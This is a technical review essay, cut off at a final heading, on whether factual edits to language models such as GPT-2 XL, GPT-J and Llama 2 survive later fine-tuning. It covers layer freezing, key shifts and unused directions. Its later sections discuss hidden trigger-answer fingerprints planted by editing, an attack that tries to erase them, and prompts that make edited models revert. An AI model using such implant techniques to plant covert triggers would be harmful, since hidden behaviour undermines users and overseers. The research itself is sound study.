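No controlled test exists. The best available substitute is Wen and Zhang's rule of stopping each run at a fixed result. This makes comparisons between editors within one task fairer, but some runs took longer than others to reach that result.

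If fine-tuning continues until the model reaches a target score, an editing method that makes the model harder to train would expose its edits to more training, which would make them look fragile. This is a real disadvantage for someone who always trains that way, but it may not matter to someone who always trains for three passes.

The rule doesn't make different tasks comparable. A loss of 3.1 on web text and an accuracy of 95% on film reviews are on different scales, and nothing suggests that reaching one changes a model as much as reaching the other. The finding that editors rank differently depending on the task is therefore sounder than any claim that one task erases more edits than another.

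A single stopping point also can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the length of training, because a model can reach the same loss through a few large updates or many small ones. To separate them, one could fine-tune copies of the same edited model at several learning rates, save each copy at regular intervals, and plot edit survival above the floor against the loss on the new task. If the curves for all the rates coincide, survival depends only on how much the model has learned, and lowering the learning rate won't protect edits. If the curves for lower rates lie higher, a lower rate would preserve more edits at the same loss, though training would take longer.

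## Does it matter which layers are edited and which are trained?

In GPT-2 XL, edits survive better the further the layers trained later are from the edited layer. Which early layer is edited makes little difference. Cheng and colleagues report that training only the unedited layers erases more edits than training the whole model. This seems to contradict the finding about distance, but part of the table behind their claim appears to come from a different model.

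### Training only the upper layers

Wen and Zhang suspected that edits would last longer if later fine-tuning didn't change the edited layer. To test this, they used ROME or single-layer fine-tuning to make each edit in layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They then fine-tuned only the layers above layer 10, 20, 30 or 40.

The more layers Wen and Zhang froze, the more edits survived. When they trained only the layers above 40, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. Pretrained facts stayed at around 80% in these experiments, so the model still lost roughly a fifth of its edits. Wen and Zhang plot the results without giving numbers, so the size of each increase is uncertain.

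Even the lowest of these thresholds left the edited layer untouched. A layer's output depends only on the layers below it, so if layers 1 to 10 are frozen, the model computes the same hidden state at layer 10 after fine-tuning as it did before. The edited matrix receives the same key and returns the same value. Yet the model lost more edits with this threshold than with the higher ones. The trained layers above must have begun to respond differently to a signal that had not changed. (GPT-2 XL uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to predict them, so this reasoning assumes that Wen and Zhang froze that matrix too.)

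Raising the threshold also reduces the number of trained layers, from 38 to 8, and this alone might help some edits survive. Wen and Zhang partly addressed this problem by stopping each copy's training at the same loss on the new task. Copies with more frozen layers needed more passes through the data to reach that loss, yet their edits survived better. But two copies can reach the same loss through changes of very different sizes, so this stopping rule can't fully separate the effect of distance from the effect of training fewer layers.

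### Moving a window of trained layers

In their other experiment, Wen and Zhang always trained a window of five neighbouring layers, froze the rest, and varied the window's position in the network. This time they made the edit in layer 10, to leave more room around it.

Edits survived least often when the window of trained layers was centred on layer 10. They survived more often when the window missed the edited layer, and more often still when it was further away. Pretrained facts survived about equally well wherever the window was. Every window had five layers, so the number of trained layers can't explain the pattern.

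Distance from the edit is still hard to separate from closeness to the output. A five-layer window can be centred at most 7 layers below layer 10 but up to 36 layers above it, so the most distant windows are all near the top of the network. Training the top layers may do little harm to an edit in any layer. Editing layer 40 and training windows far below it would show whether distance from the edit or closeness to the output matters.

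In GPT-2 XL, MALMEN's edits mostly lasted about as well as pretrained facts, even though they were in layers 43 to 48 and the later fine-tuning trained those layers too. Training an edited layer therefore doesn't always erase the edit. One possible reason is that an edit near the output has few layers after it that could start to process its signal incorrectly. Another is that MALMEN writes facts differently. Wen and Zhang chose the late layers because MALMEN's edits succeeded more often there, not to test either explanation.

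They suggest that an edit is concentrated in the layer that holds it, while a pretrained fact is spread over many layers and so depends less on any one of them. This is plausible, but the steady survival of pretrained facts is weak evidence for it. Pretrained facts survived almost entirely even when Wen and Zhang trained every layer after editing, so a better choice of layers could have prevented very little loss.

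### A contrary result from Llama 2

Cheng and colleagues initially expected that training only the edited layers would remove edits and that training only the other layers would preserve them. They used MEMIT and AlphaEdit to edit layers 4 to 8 of Llama 2 and layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA or DoRA. Their main example is Llama 2 with AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact. For 100 edits, they report efficacy of 96% before fine-tuning and 98% after training all layers, but only 66% after training only the edited layers and 72% after training only the others.

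The study concluded that both kinds of selective training remove more edits than training the whole model. It first appeared in November 2025 and was revised in December under the title *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*. The 2026 version still makes the claim in its abstract and calls the result for non-edited layers surprising.

The figures conflict with the study's own main results for Llama 2, which the first version gives in full in its appendix. The table compares the efficacy scores, in percent:

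| Condition | Layer experiment, labelled Llama 2 | Main results, GPT-2 XL | Main results, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 20.00 | 20.00 | 11.37 |
| 100 edits, before fine-tuning | 96.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 100 edits, all layers trained | 98.00 | 98.00 | 61.00 |
| 1,000 edits, before fine-tuning | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.10 |
| 1,000 edits, all layers trained | 90.55 | 90.55 | 56.90 |

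Four of the five scores from the layer experiment are identical to GPT-2 XL's to the second decimal. The fifth, 96.00, is GPT-2 XL's score after LoRA fine-tuning rather than before it. The paraphrase and neighbourhood scores in these columns also match GPT-2 XL's. This many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone probably copied these columns from the wrong model's table.

The columns for selective training don't seem to have this problem. Their neighbourhood scores range from 79.5% to 83.6%, close to Llama 2's 82% to 84% in the main results after DoRA fine-tuning. The scores on the new tasks all seem to be Llama 2's as well. When all layers were trained, the model averaged 81.70% on these tasks with 100 edits and 81.00% with 1,000, whereas GPT-2 XL stayed below 40% in every configuration.

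### Putting the Llama 2 results back

The main results allow a rough repair. DoRA is the right method to use, because the two all-layer scores from GPT-2 XL are its DoRA scores. LoRA would also fit the task scores badly, since Llama 2 averaged only 36.11% on the new tasks after 1,000 of these edits and LoRA fine-tuning. With Llama 2's own scores in place, the comparison looks like this, in percent:

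| Layers trained | Efficacy, 100 edits | Efficacy, 1,000 edits | Paraphrase, 100 edits | Paraphrase, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 99.10 | 77.50 | 67.80 |
| All | 61.00 | 56.90 | 49.50 | 42.85 |
| Edited only | 66.00 | 57.80 | 68.00 | 60.95 |
| Non-edited only | 72.00 | 60.30 | 64.00 | 54.40 |

Training all layers now erases the most edits by every measure, and the surprising result disappears. It would also disappear with the LoRA scores, which are 66.00% for 100 edits, tied with training only the edited layers, and 52.40% for 1,000 edits, the lowest of the three.

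The differences in efficacy are small, and by that measure alone the three kinds of training could be equally destructive. If each edit counts as an independent trial, the 95% interval for the gap between training all layers and training only the non-edited ones is about 11 ± 13 points for 100 edits and 3.4 ± 4.3 points for 1,000. The scores may also come from separate training runs, which would add variation.

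The paraphrase scores differ more. With 1,000 edits, the model passed 54.40% of the rewordings after training only the non-edited layers and 42.85% after training all layers. An unedited Llama 2 passes 40.32% after DoRA fine-tuning, so training every layer removed nearly all of the edits' effect on rewordings. Training only the edited layers lowered the paraphrase score least, but it lowered efficacy more than training only the non-edited layers did.

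An edited layer still seems to matter more than an unedited one. AlphaEdit changed only five of Llama 2's 32 layers. Training those five erased 34 of the 100 edits, while training the other 27 erased 28. Together, that is more than the 39 edits erased by training every layer, perhaps because training only a few layers has to change each of them more to learn the same task.

### The GPT-J results

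GPT-J gives a different order again. The case that matches the main results has 100 MEMIT edits from zsRE, followed by DoRA fine-tuning. Efficacy was 99.07% before fine-tuning and then:

- 89.87% after training all layers
- 95.79% after training only the edited layers
- 86.39% after training only the non-edited layers.

Here, training only the non-edited layers erases more of the edits than training all layers, as Cheng and colleagues claim. But the gap is only 3.5 points with 100 edits, and it comes from one case. Their other GPT-J case doesn't help settle the question, because efficacy stayed at 100% under all three kinds of training.

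The score after training only the edited layers may be high because the model learned much less, and so may have changed less. Cheng and colleagues' average for GPT-J's new tasks repeats the Llama 2 figures, but GPT-J's scores on the individual tasks average about 67.1% after training all layers, 65.8% after training only the non-edited layers and 40.5% after training only the edited layers. Under Wen and Zhang's stopping rule, training would have continued until the model caught up, and it might then have lost more edits.

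### Can the two studies both be right?

The studies mostly agree once the Llama 2 scores are restored. Cheng and colleagues froze only the five or six edited layers and trained all the others. Wen and Zhang's results suggest that this should protect edits only slightly, because training the layers just above an edit can also stop it from working. In their threshold experiment, edits survived best when many frozen layers separated the edited layers from the trained ones.

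Training layers below the edit can also damage it by changing the keys that reach the edited matrix. In Llama 2, the non-edited layers include layers 1 to 3, which are directly below the edit. Wen and Zhang froze everything below the edit in their threshold experiment, which avoided this source of damage.

If Holmov and colleagues are right about the role of attention in the layers above an edit, the edit also depends on those layers, which it didn't change. Fine-tuning that alters this attention can then remove the new answer even if the edited matrix is unchanged.

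The two studies also used different editors, models and training methods. Wen and Zhang tested layer choice only in GPT-2 XL and edited one fact in each copy of the model, whereas Cheng and colleagues edited at least 100 facts in each model. Neither study shows how much freezing layers would protect the edits in a current model with many of them.

### What freezing costs

Wen and Zhang warn that freezing layers limits what the model can learn from fine-tuning and makes training less efficient. If earlier edits occupy every layer, freezing the edited layers would leave nothing to train.

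Freezing the edited layers in Llama 2 lowered its average score on the new tasks. With 100 edits, the score fell from 81.70% to 80.61%, a small loss in exchange for keeping perhaps 11 more edits. With 1,000 edits, it fell from 81.00% to 72.46%, while efficacy was only 3.4 points higher than after training all layers. The number of edits shouldn't affect which layers can be trained, so this larger drop may be partly due to variation between runs.

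Training only the edited layers lowers accuracy much more. The average across the eight tasks fell to about 65% with both 100 and 1,000 edits. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the likeliest of four endings to a short scene, accuracy fell from 89.00% to 32.10% with 1,000 edits, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The other seven tasks lost almost 10 points each on average and together account for more than half of the total fall, although Cheng and colleagues describe HellaSwag as the one exception to an otherwise mild loss.

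The paper recommends training only the edited layers to remove unwanted edits when performance on the new tasks isn't the priority. It supports this by comparing a fall in edit efficacy of nearly 45% with a fall in task scores of 24%, but its own figures give relative falls of 31% (from 96% to 66%) and 20% (from 81.70% to 65.43%). In the corrected comparison, training all of Llama 2's layers erased at least as many edits and left the model much better at its new tasks, which removes most of the reason to train only the edited ones. An early version of the paper also contradicts itself, since its conclusion states that tuning the edited layers doesn't help to remove covert edits.

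For both purposes, selective training requires whoever fine-tunes the model to know which layers were edited. A company that made its own corrections will have a record of this, but someone who downloads a model with a hidden edit would have to find the edit or guess its layers from the usual settings of popular editing methods.

### Where the edit goes

Wen and Zhang found that edits to GPT-2 XL survived about equally well in every early layer they tried. They made the edits with ROME and single-layer fine-tuning, then trained the whole model on instructions. A developer who can't control later training therefore may not be able to protect an edit by choosing a different early layer.

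They describe the early layers as those before layer 10, so the result covers only about the bottom fifth of the network. It doesn't cover layer 18, where Meng and colleagues placed ROME's edits in this model. Wen and Zhang's main experiments used layer 6, which may partly explain why they found ROME's edits fragile. Fine-tuning can change 42 layers above an edit in layer 6, compared with 30 above an edit in layer 18. The choice of layer could also make no difference, as it made none among the early layers.

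Spreading an edit over several layers may also help it survive, since Chen and colleagues linked storage in more layers to better retention of facts taught by ordinary fine-tuning. MEMIT already spreads its edits this way, but Wen and Zhang's comparison with ROME doesn't show whether this helps, because they made ten edits to each copy of the model with MEMIT and only one with ROME. A fairer test would use MEMIT to write the same single fact into one layer of one copy and six layers of another.

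### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Locate-then-edit methods are named for the idea that an editor should find where a model stores a fact and change it there. If this idea were right, an edit there might also last longest, since the rest of the network already retrieves the fact from that place.

Hase and colleagues tested the first part of this idea in 2023. For each fact, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked, and found almost no relation. Some layers were better to edit than others, but the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did. Tracing shows which hidden states carry a fact when the model answers a question, but choosing where to edit requires knowing which weights can be changed to produce a different answer.

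Wen and Zhang's edits fit this finding. In GPT-2 XL, the effect that Meng and colleagues traced was strongest at layer 15, yet Wen and Zhang's edits to layers 1, 6 and 10 all succeeded. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* tested edits made by fine-tuning at every layer of three newer models, training either the whole layer, its attention part, its feed-forward network, or a single feed-forward matrix. New facts from zsRE could be added in almost all of these places. Side effects varied more, and training feed-forward networks in the middle and later layers did the least harm to the models' other abilities.

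That is a reason to edit higher in the network than Wen and Zhang did with ROME, but it isn't evidence about later fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have compared edits in traced layers with edits elsewhere after the same further training. Almost any layer can hold a new fact at first, so success immediately after editing doesn't show which layer will retain the fact.

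## Why does fine-tuning erode edits?

No experiment has yet settled why fine-tuning erodes edits. The algebra of an edit shows that the loss can occur in the edited matrix, in the layers below it, or in the layers above it. Researchers have also proposed four causes, each supported by indirect evidence: large shifts in the model's hidden states, storing the edit in directions that training can overwrite, storing it in too few layers, and shortcuts that tie a subject's name to a new answer.

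### Where the edited signal can be lost

After an edit, the matrix Ŵ returns the value v∗ for the key k∗. Suppose that fine-tuning adds a change E to this matrix and, by altering the layers below, shifts the subject's key by d. The matrix then returns

(Ŵ + E)(k∗ + d) = v∗ + Ek∗ + Ŵd + Ed.

Ek∗ is the change in output caused by the change to the matrix, and Ŵd is the change caused by the shift in the key. Ed comes from both together and is small if both are small. The layers above may also respond differently to the same output, so an edit can fail even if the matrix still returns exactly v∗. This must have happened when Wen and Zhang trained only layers above the edit, since that left both E and d at zero.

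For plain gradient descent, Ek∗ depends on how much the training text resembles the edited subject. Each training token contributes a gradient δkᵀ, where k is the key that enters the matrix and δ is the error signal from the layers above. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) uses this to show that such updates always lie in the span of the inputs, which means that every row of E is a weighted sum of training keys. With learning rate η,

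Ek∗ = −η(δ₁(k₁ᵀk∗) + δ₂(k₂ᵀk∗) + …).

A training key at right angles to k∗ contributes nothing, while one pointing in the same direction contributes a lot. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that new facts do the most damage to old facts about similar subjects.

Matrix size can't explain much by itself about why edits last better in some models than in others. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits in larger matrices might last better because keys with more dimensions can overlap less. They offer this as the reason GPT-J lost 15.9% of its zsRE efficacy on average, compared with 39.9% for Llama 2 and 40.8% for GPT-2 XL. They give the matrix size as 16,384 × 4,096 in GPT-J and 14,336 × 4,096 in Llama 2, although the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 actually has 11,008 × 4,096. But GPT-2 XL's matrix is only 6,400 × 1,600, less than a quarter the size of Llama 2's, and the two models lost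 about the same share of their efficacy.

### How a shifted key weakens a ROME edit

ROME leaves the old matrix W in place and adds a term to it, so that Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. For the original key, the added term contributes v∗ − Wk∗, the full difference between the new value and the old one. For the shifted key k∗ + d, it contributes the same vector multiplied by

s = 1 + (k∗ᵀC⁻¹d) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

C⁻¹ magnifies directions that ordinary text rarely uses, so a small shift in one of these can remove much of the edit. Suppose keys have two dimensions, C is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, and k∗ is (1, 0.2). The denominator is then 1 + 4 = 5. A shift of (0, −0.1) makes the numerator −2, which leaves 60% of the edit. A shift of (−0.1, 0) makes it −0.1, which leaves 98%. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the formula.

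The example also assumes that the rare dimension shifts as far as the common one. Ordinary keys have a typical size of 1 in the common dimension and 0.1 in the rare one, so a shift of 0.1 is relatively much larger in the rare dimension. If fine-tuning moved each dimension by a tenth of its typical size, the rare dimension would shift by only 0.01, and 96% of the edit would remain. A shift of (0, 0.1), opposite in direction to the example's, would strengthen the edit to 140%.

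This sensitivity results from how ROME protects other facts. If ROME ignored C and treated all directions alike, 98% of the edit would survive the shift in the rare dimension, instead of 60%. But an ordinary key such as (1, 0) would then receive 96% of the edit's effect instead of 20%.

Nobody appears to have measured s after fine-tuning, but Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured a closely related similarity between keys in Llama 2. They changed the prompt but not the weights. On their scale, the original key scores 1.0. When they rephrased the subject, for example as "Republic of Slovenia" instead of "Slovenia", the similarity usually fell below 0.4. When they added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

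Keys can thus move a long way even when the subject stays the same. Yet ROME's edits still worked for 61.0% of the rephrased subjects and 89.8% of the prompts with added text, compared with 100% of the original prompts. Many edits must still work after losing much of their signal, perhaps because ROME makes the new answer much more probable than it needs to be. A shift that leaves 60% of an edit's signal therefore won't necessarily change the model's answer.

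The formula also predicts what should replace a weakened edit. The output for the shifted key is

s·v∗ + (1 − s)·Wk∗ + Wd.

At s = 0.6, this is 60% of the new value and 40% of the old one, plus whatever the old matrix returns for the shift. Yan and colleagues likewise describe an edit as a patch that counters the old knowledge without removing it. If shifted keys caused most of the loss, the original answer should tend to return as the edit fades. In Wen and Zhang's experiments, it rarely returned, and a related answer such as Intel usually appeared instead.

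This is evidence against shifted keys being the only cause, but it is not conclusive, because a mixture of the values for Apple and Microsoft might favour a third company.

### Does fine-tuning drown out the edit?

Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' hidden states. They ran 80 prompts, 40 about edited facts and 40 from the fine-tuning tasks, through four versions each of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2: untouched, edited, fine-tuned, and both edited and fine-tuned. At each layer, they measured how far each version's hidden state had moved from the untouched model's, averaged over the prompts.

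Fine-tuning moved the hidden states much further than editing did, and it affected more of the network. An edit's effects appeared mainly from the edited layers onwards. The two kinds of shift were nearly at right angles to each other. Cheng and colleagues infer that the broad drift from fine-tuning can overwrite an edit's small, local changes.

The difference in size is less informative than it looks, because half the prompts are unrelated to the edits. A good edit should leave the hidden states for those prompts unchanged, which keeps its average shift small, whereas fine-tuning should change how the model handles the tasks it was trained on.

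Another of their analyses suggests that this matters. They plotted the two groups of prompts separately for GPT-J using UMAP, a method that shows high-dimensional vectors in a few dimensions and aims to keep nearby vectors close together. The fine-tuned models stood apart on the task prompts, but all four models' points were mixed together on the prompts about edited facts. UMAP distorts distances, so the plot can't show that fine-tuning barely moved the states that matter to the edits, but it gives little support to the idea that a large drift overwhelmed the edits.

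If fine-tuning shifts the hidden state at right angles to an edit's shift, it doesn't cancel the edit. Let e be the edit's shift and f the shift from fine-tuning. The combined shift e + f still contains all of e. If f is three times as long as e, the cosine between e + f and e falls to 1/√10, or about 0.32, even though the component along e hasn't changed. Later layers may still respond less to the edit, because transformers rescale the hidden state before each step and a large f then leaves e a smaller share of the total.

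Two unrelated changes would also usually be nearly at right angles. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016.

The four models would allow a better measurement. Subtracting the fine-tuned model's hidden state from that of the edited and fine-tuned model gives the edit's remaining effect. Comparing this with the edit's effect before fine-tuning would show how much survives at each layer. If the effect stays intact up to the last layers but the answer changes, drift elsewhere in the hidden state is a plausible cause. If the effect has shrunk at the edited layer, the loss began at or before that layer.

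Cheng and colleagues also compared 20 stable edits with 20 that fine-tuning erased. Before fine-tuning, the erased edits had produced smaller shifts than the stable ones in all three models, which fits the idea that weak edits disappear first. They also report that the shifts of erased edits pointed slightly more in the direction of fine-tuning, but the paper's text and plot labels contradict each other about which group was closer to that direction, so this result is unusable for now.

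The difference in size is only a correlation. The two groups contain different facts, and another property of those facts, such as how common the new answer is, could affect both the size of the shift and whether the edit survives.

Testing whether an edit's size itself matters would require editing the same facts at different sizes. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* uses a suitable method for a different purpose. The method rescales an edit's value vector to a chosen length without changing its direction. One could make the same edits at several lengths, discard any facts for which the weakest version fails, and fine-tune each edited copy in the same way.

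### Can fine-tuning overwrite AlphaEdit's unused directions?

AlphaEdit writes its edits only in directions that the model's stored facts hardly use. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that this makes the edits fragile. In their account, these directions have almost no effect on the model's output and so don't affect the loss during fine-tuning, which lets training put new or conflicting information there.

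With plain gradient descent, the same premise leads to the opposite conclusion. If a direction doesn't affect the loss, its gradient is zero and training leaves it alone. AlphaEdit's matrix P projects a key onto the unused directions. If the training keys have no component in them, Pkᵢ = 0 for every training key, and so

EP = −η(δ₁(Pk₁)ᵀ + δ₂(Pk₂)ᵀ + …) = 0.

Fine-tuning then can't change the part of the matrix where AlphaEdit stored the edit. This protection is partial because E can still act on the rest of the edit's key. AlphaEdit also estimates the unused directions from Wikipedia facts, and text such as multiple-choice questions may use some of those directions.

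However, common training methods don't follow the plain gradient. Adam, the optimiser behind most fine-tuning, divides each entry of the gradient by a running measure of that entry's size. If a training key is (1, 0.5), a plain update is proportional to (1, 0.5) and has no effect in the perpendicular direction (0.5, −1). Adam's first update makes the two entries equal, so it is proportional to (1, 1). Its dot product with (0.5, −1) is −0.5, so it does have an effect in that direction.

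Wen and Zhang trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This shrinkage affects all directions, but at their settings for web text it would reduce the weights by only about 0.02% over 470 updates, which is too little to matter.

LoRA can also affect unused directions because its matrix A starts with random numbers. Each row of the adapter BA is a combination of A's rows, which overlap slightly with almost every direction. If A has normally distributed entries, the first update typically affects a key at right angles to the training key about 1/√r as much as it affects the training key, where r is the adapter's rank. At rank 16, the ratio is about a quarter. This applies only if the adapter covers the edited matrix, which it doesn't when LoRA is applied only to attention.

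The conjecture could therefore hold for the fine-tuning methods people use. But Adam and LoRA also change the weights in the directions that MEMIT uses, so this is no reason to expect fine-tuning to erode AlphaEdit's edits more than MEMIT's.

Shifted keys offer a better reason. For a single AlphaEdit edit with no earlier ones, the update formula reduces to R k∗ᵀP / (1 + k∗ᵀPk∗), so a shift d multiplies the edit's contribution by

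1 + (k∗ᵀPd) / (k∗ᵀPk∗).

This is ROME's factor with P in place of C⁻¹. If P keeps only the rare dimension in the two-dimensional example, the shift of (0, −0.1) leaves 50% of the edit, compared with 60% for ROME, while the shift of (−0.1, 0) leaves all of it. AlphaEdit's edits may therefore be especially sensitive to changes in the layers below, even if nothing overwrites the edited matrix. In practice, this depends on how far fine-tuning moves keys in the unused directions.

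The layer experiments suggest that at least some of the loss comes from changes outside the edited layers. When Cheng and colleagues froze the edited layers of Llama 2 and trained the rest, efficacy for 100 AlphaEdit edits still fell to 72%. Fine-tuning couldn't change the edited matrices, so the loss must have come from layers below or above them.

It is also unclear whether fine-tuning generally erodes AlphaEdit's edits more than MEMIT's. With 100 zsRE edits in Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered efficacy by 35.4 points for AlphaEdit and 9.7 for MEMIT. With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, it lowered MEMIT's score by 4.8 points but did not lower AlphaEdit's.

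In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit and MEMIT both scored about 62% after 10,000 zsRE edits. After full fine-tuning, AlphaEdit fell to 22.1%, roughly the score of an unedited model, while MEMIT was still at 63.4%. The gap is large and in the predicted direction, but the same MEMIT edits fell to 20.3% after LoRA. It is odd that full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, did them no harm. Someone would need to repeat these runs before the gap could count as strong evidence.

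A direct test of the conjecture needs no further training. In a model whose AlphaEdit edits have faded, one can compute the change E that fine-tuning made to each edited matrix and replace it with E(I − P), which removes only the part in the unused directions. If the edits return, fine-tuning had overwritten them in those directions; otherwise, the cause lies elsewhere.

### One layer or many

Wen and Zhang suggest that edits are fragile because they sit in one layer, while pretrained facts are spread over many. This explanation works only if fine-tuning disturbs those layers at least partly independently. If six layers each supply a sixth of the signal for an answer, and fine-tuning changes each contribution independently by about 30%, the errors partly cancel and the total changes by about 30%/√6, or 12%. But if a change lower in the network disturbs all six contributions in the same way,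 the total still changes by about 30%.

Cheng and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from distributed storage. The editors they use, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, write each fact across several layers, and they suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts the coordination between these layers. MEMIT does depend on this coordination, because it computes each layer's share of the edit after editing the layers below. If fine-tuning weakens one layer's contribution, the other layers don't compensate, and the keys that reach the layers above also change.

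So edits might be fragile because they use one layer or because they use several. These hypotheses are compatible if redundancy protects a fact more than the number of layers does. A fact is redundant if the model can still retrieve it after one of the contributing layers fails. MEMIT's edits use several layers but are not designed to be redundant, since each layer supplies only part of what is needed.

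Pretrained facts may have more redundancy than edited ones, because training on many texts can build several ways to reach the same answer. But nobody seems to have tested whether this is why they survive fine-tuning. One could block each layer's feed-forward contribution in turn, find which pretrained facts the model can still recall, and check whether those facts survive fine-tuning better than others that had the same probability beforehand.

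### Are edits only keyword associations?

A rival explanation is that edits erode because of what they teach the model. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* argues that locate-then-edit methods link the subject's name to the new answer and largely ignore the words in between. An edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to "English" would then make the model say "English" after her name in many contexts, including ones where that answer is wrong.

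Its main test adds the word "not". The study made 2,000 edits on each of four test sets with nine editors, then compared how often the model produced the new answer after the original prompt and after a negated one, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The results for Llama 3, in percent, include two test sets besides CounterFact and zsRE:

| Test set | MEMIT, original prompt | MEMIT, negated prompt | AlphaEdit, original prompt | AlphaEdit, negated prompt |
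|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 95.6 | 73.1 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.2 | 87.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 91.4 | 53.4 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 65.4 | 4.2 |

Negation also made little difference when it was part of the edit. After MEMIT edits with CounterFact sentences of the form "X is not Y", the model still answered Y to the positive prompt 81.5% of the time. In a separate test with Qwen2.5, the model gave the new answer to 93.4% of CounterFact prompts after MEMIT edits, but it judged only 37.3% of the matching statements correctly when asked if they were true or false.

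These results show that many edits are narrower than a fact ought to be, but not that all edits are just keyword links, since on Wiki-CounterFact the edited models almost always accounted for the negation. Unedited models may also handle "not" badly. If one completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", the problem isn't specific to edits.

Other work also finds that edits depend heavily on context. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies edited models that return to their original answers when given carefully written prompts. Gu and colleagues gave Llama 3 a passage that supported its original answer, then asked a multiple-choice question. The passage reduced how often the model chose the new answer from 79.4% to 5.9% after editing with AlphaEdit, and from 33.7% to 14.0% without editing. Some drop was to be expected,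 but with the passage, the edited model chose the new answer less often than the unedited one.

None of these studies fine-tuned its edited models, so the idea that shallow edits are fragile is a guess. Cheng and colleagues mention keyword substitution as a possible explanation for their results and leave it to later work. Two findings give reason to doubt that shallowness makes edits fragile. The fingerprints in *FPEdit* tie a chosen trigger to a chosen response, which is about as shallow as an association can be, and nearly all of them survived full fine-tuning. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also score similarly on the negation test, so this kind of shallowness can't explain a large difference in how long their edits last.

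Separating shallowness from weakness would require edits of the same facts that differ in only one of the two. Researchers could compute one set of value vectors from the usual prompts and another from prompts that also include negations and true-or-false questions. They would rescale both sets of vectors to the same length and keep only the facts for which both versions gave the new answer with about the same probability. If the broader edits survived the same fine-tuning better, shallowness would be part of the cause. If survival depended only on the length of the vectors, the strength of the signal would be the better explanation.

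A second experiment could show where in the model an edit is lost, regardless of what the edit taught. For each edit that fine-tuning erased, the experiment would rerun the fine-tuned model, replacing the edited layer's output at the subject's last token with the value recorded before fine-tuning. If the edited answer returned, the damage would be in the edited matrix or in the keys that reach it, and restoring only the matrix to its values from before fine-tuning would show which. If the answer did not return, the later layers would have stopped responding to the edit.

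## Can edits be made to last?

Some edits last. Researchers have used AlphaEdit-style updates to hide ownership marks in language models, and in the best results nearly every mark survived fine-tuning. But a mark is an easier case than a factual correction, because its designers can choose any prompt and answer. Nobody appears to have made ordinary factual edits last as well, and most methods proposed for protecting edits during later training have not been tested on edits.

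### Ten marks that survived full fine-tuning

The fingerprints in *FPEdit* let a developer recognise a stolen copy of a model by giving it secret prompts. Each fingerprint pairs a trigger with an answer, such as "TAXONOMIC GENUS" with "CANIS", or "CELEBRITY ANALOGY" with "STEPHEN CURRY". The designers chose ten pairs that look plausible, are easy to insert, and have answers that an unedited model is unlikely to give, so the success rate without the edit should be close to zero.

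They wrote the pairs into early feed-forward layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J, and 4 to 8 in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B). They then trained each model for three epochs on one of three instruction datasets, with 15,000 to 52,000 examples each. Afterward, they gave the model each trigger ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counted the responses that began with the right answer. Between 94% and 100% of responses did, after both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

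The study also inserted the same pairs in two other ways, with standard AlphaEdit and with ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of correct responses after later full fine-tuning, averaged over the three datasets:

| Model | Pairs taught by fine-tuning | AlphaEdit | FPEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 76.3 | 71.7 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.3 | 86.0 | 94.7 |
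| GPT-J | 89.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

The pairs taught by fine-tuning averaged 72.8% before the later training and 78.0% after it. The models had learned them poorly to begin with and the average did not fall, so the low scores don't show that such facts fade faster than edits. Mistral's three scores in this condition are identical to those of another fingerprinting method in the same study, which suggests a copying error.

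Standard AlphaEdit's results are more informative. It kept all ten pairs in Llama 2 after full fine-tuning on each of the three datasets. Cheng and colleagues used the same editor on the same layers of the same model to make 100 CounterFact edits, and efficacy fell to 48% after full fine-tuning, about what an unedited model scored. FPEdit's improvements can't explain this difference, because standard AlphaEdit doesn't have them. After LoRA fine-tuning, AlphaEdit averaged 98.3% across the four models and FPEdit averaged 99.6%.

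A lower learning rate may explain why the marks survived later training, but *FPEdit* doesn't report the rate for that training. It does give rates for optimising the value vector (5 × 10⁻¹ in GPT-J and 5 × 10⁻² in the other models) and for teaching the pairs by fine-tuning (2 × 10⁻⁵). The loss curves for Llama 2 show that the later training converged.

Another test, which does report its learning rate, used MEraser, a method that tries to erase unknown fingerprints by training on deliberately mismatched data. With LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the fingerprints' success rate in Llama 2 fell from 100% to 81% after ten epochs and 77% after thirty, then stayed there until the end of this long attack, at fifty epochs.

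The main weakness is that the experiment tested only ten facts. Asking about each fact ten times measures how reliably a model answers, but doesn't increase the number of facts tested. Even if the ten were a random sample of possible marks, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true survival rate as low as 69%. They were not a random sample, because the designers chose them partly for how well they could be inserted.

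### Suppressing the runners-up

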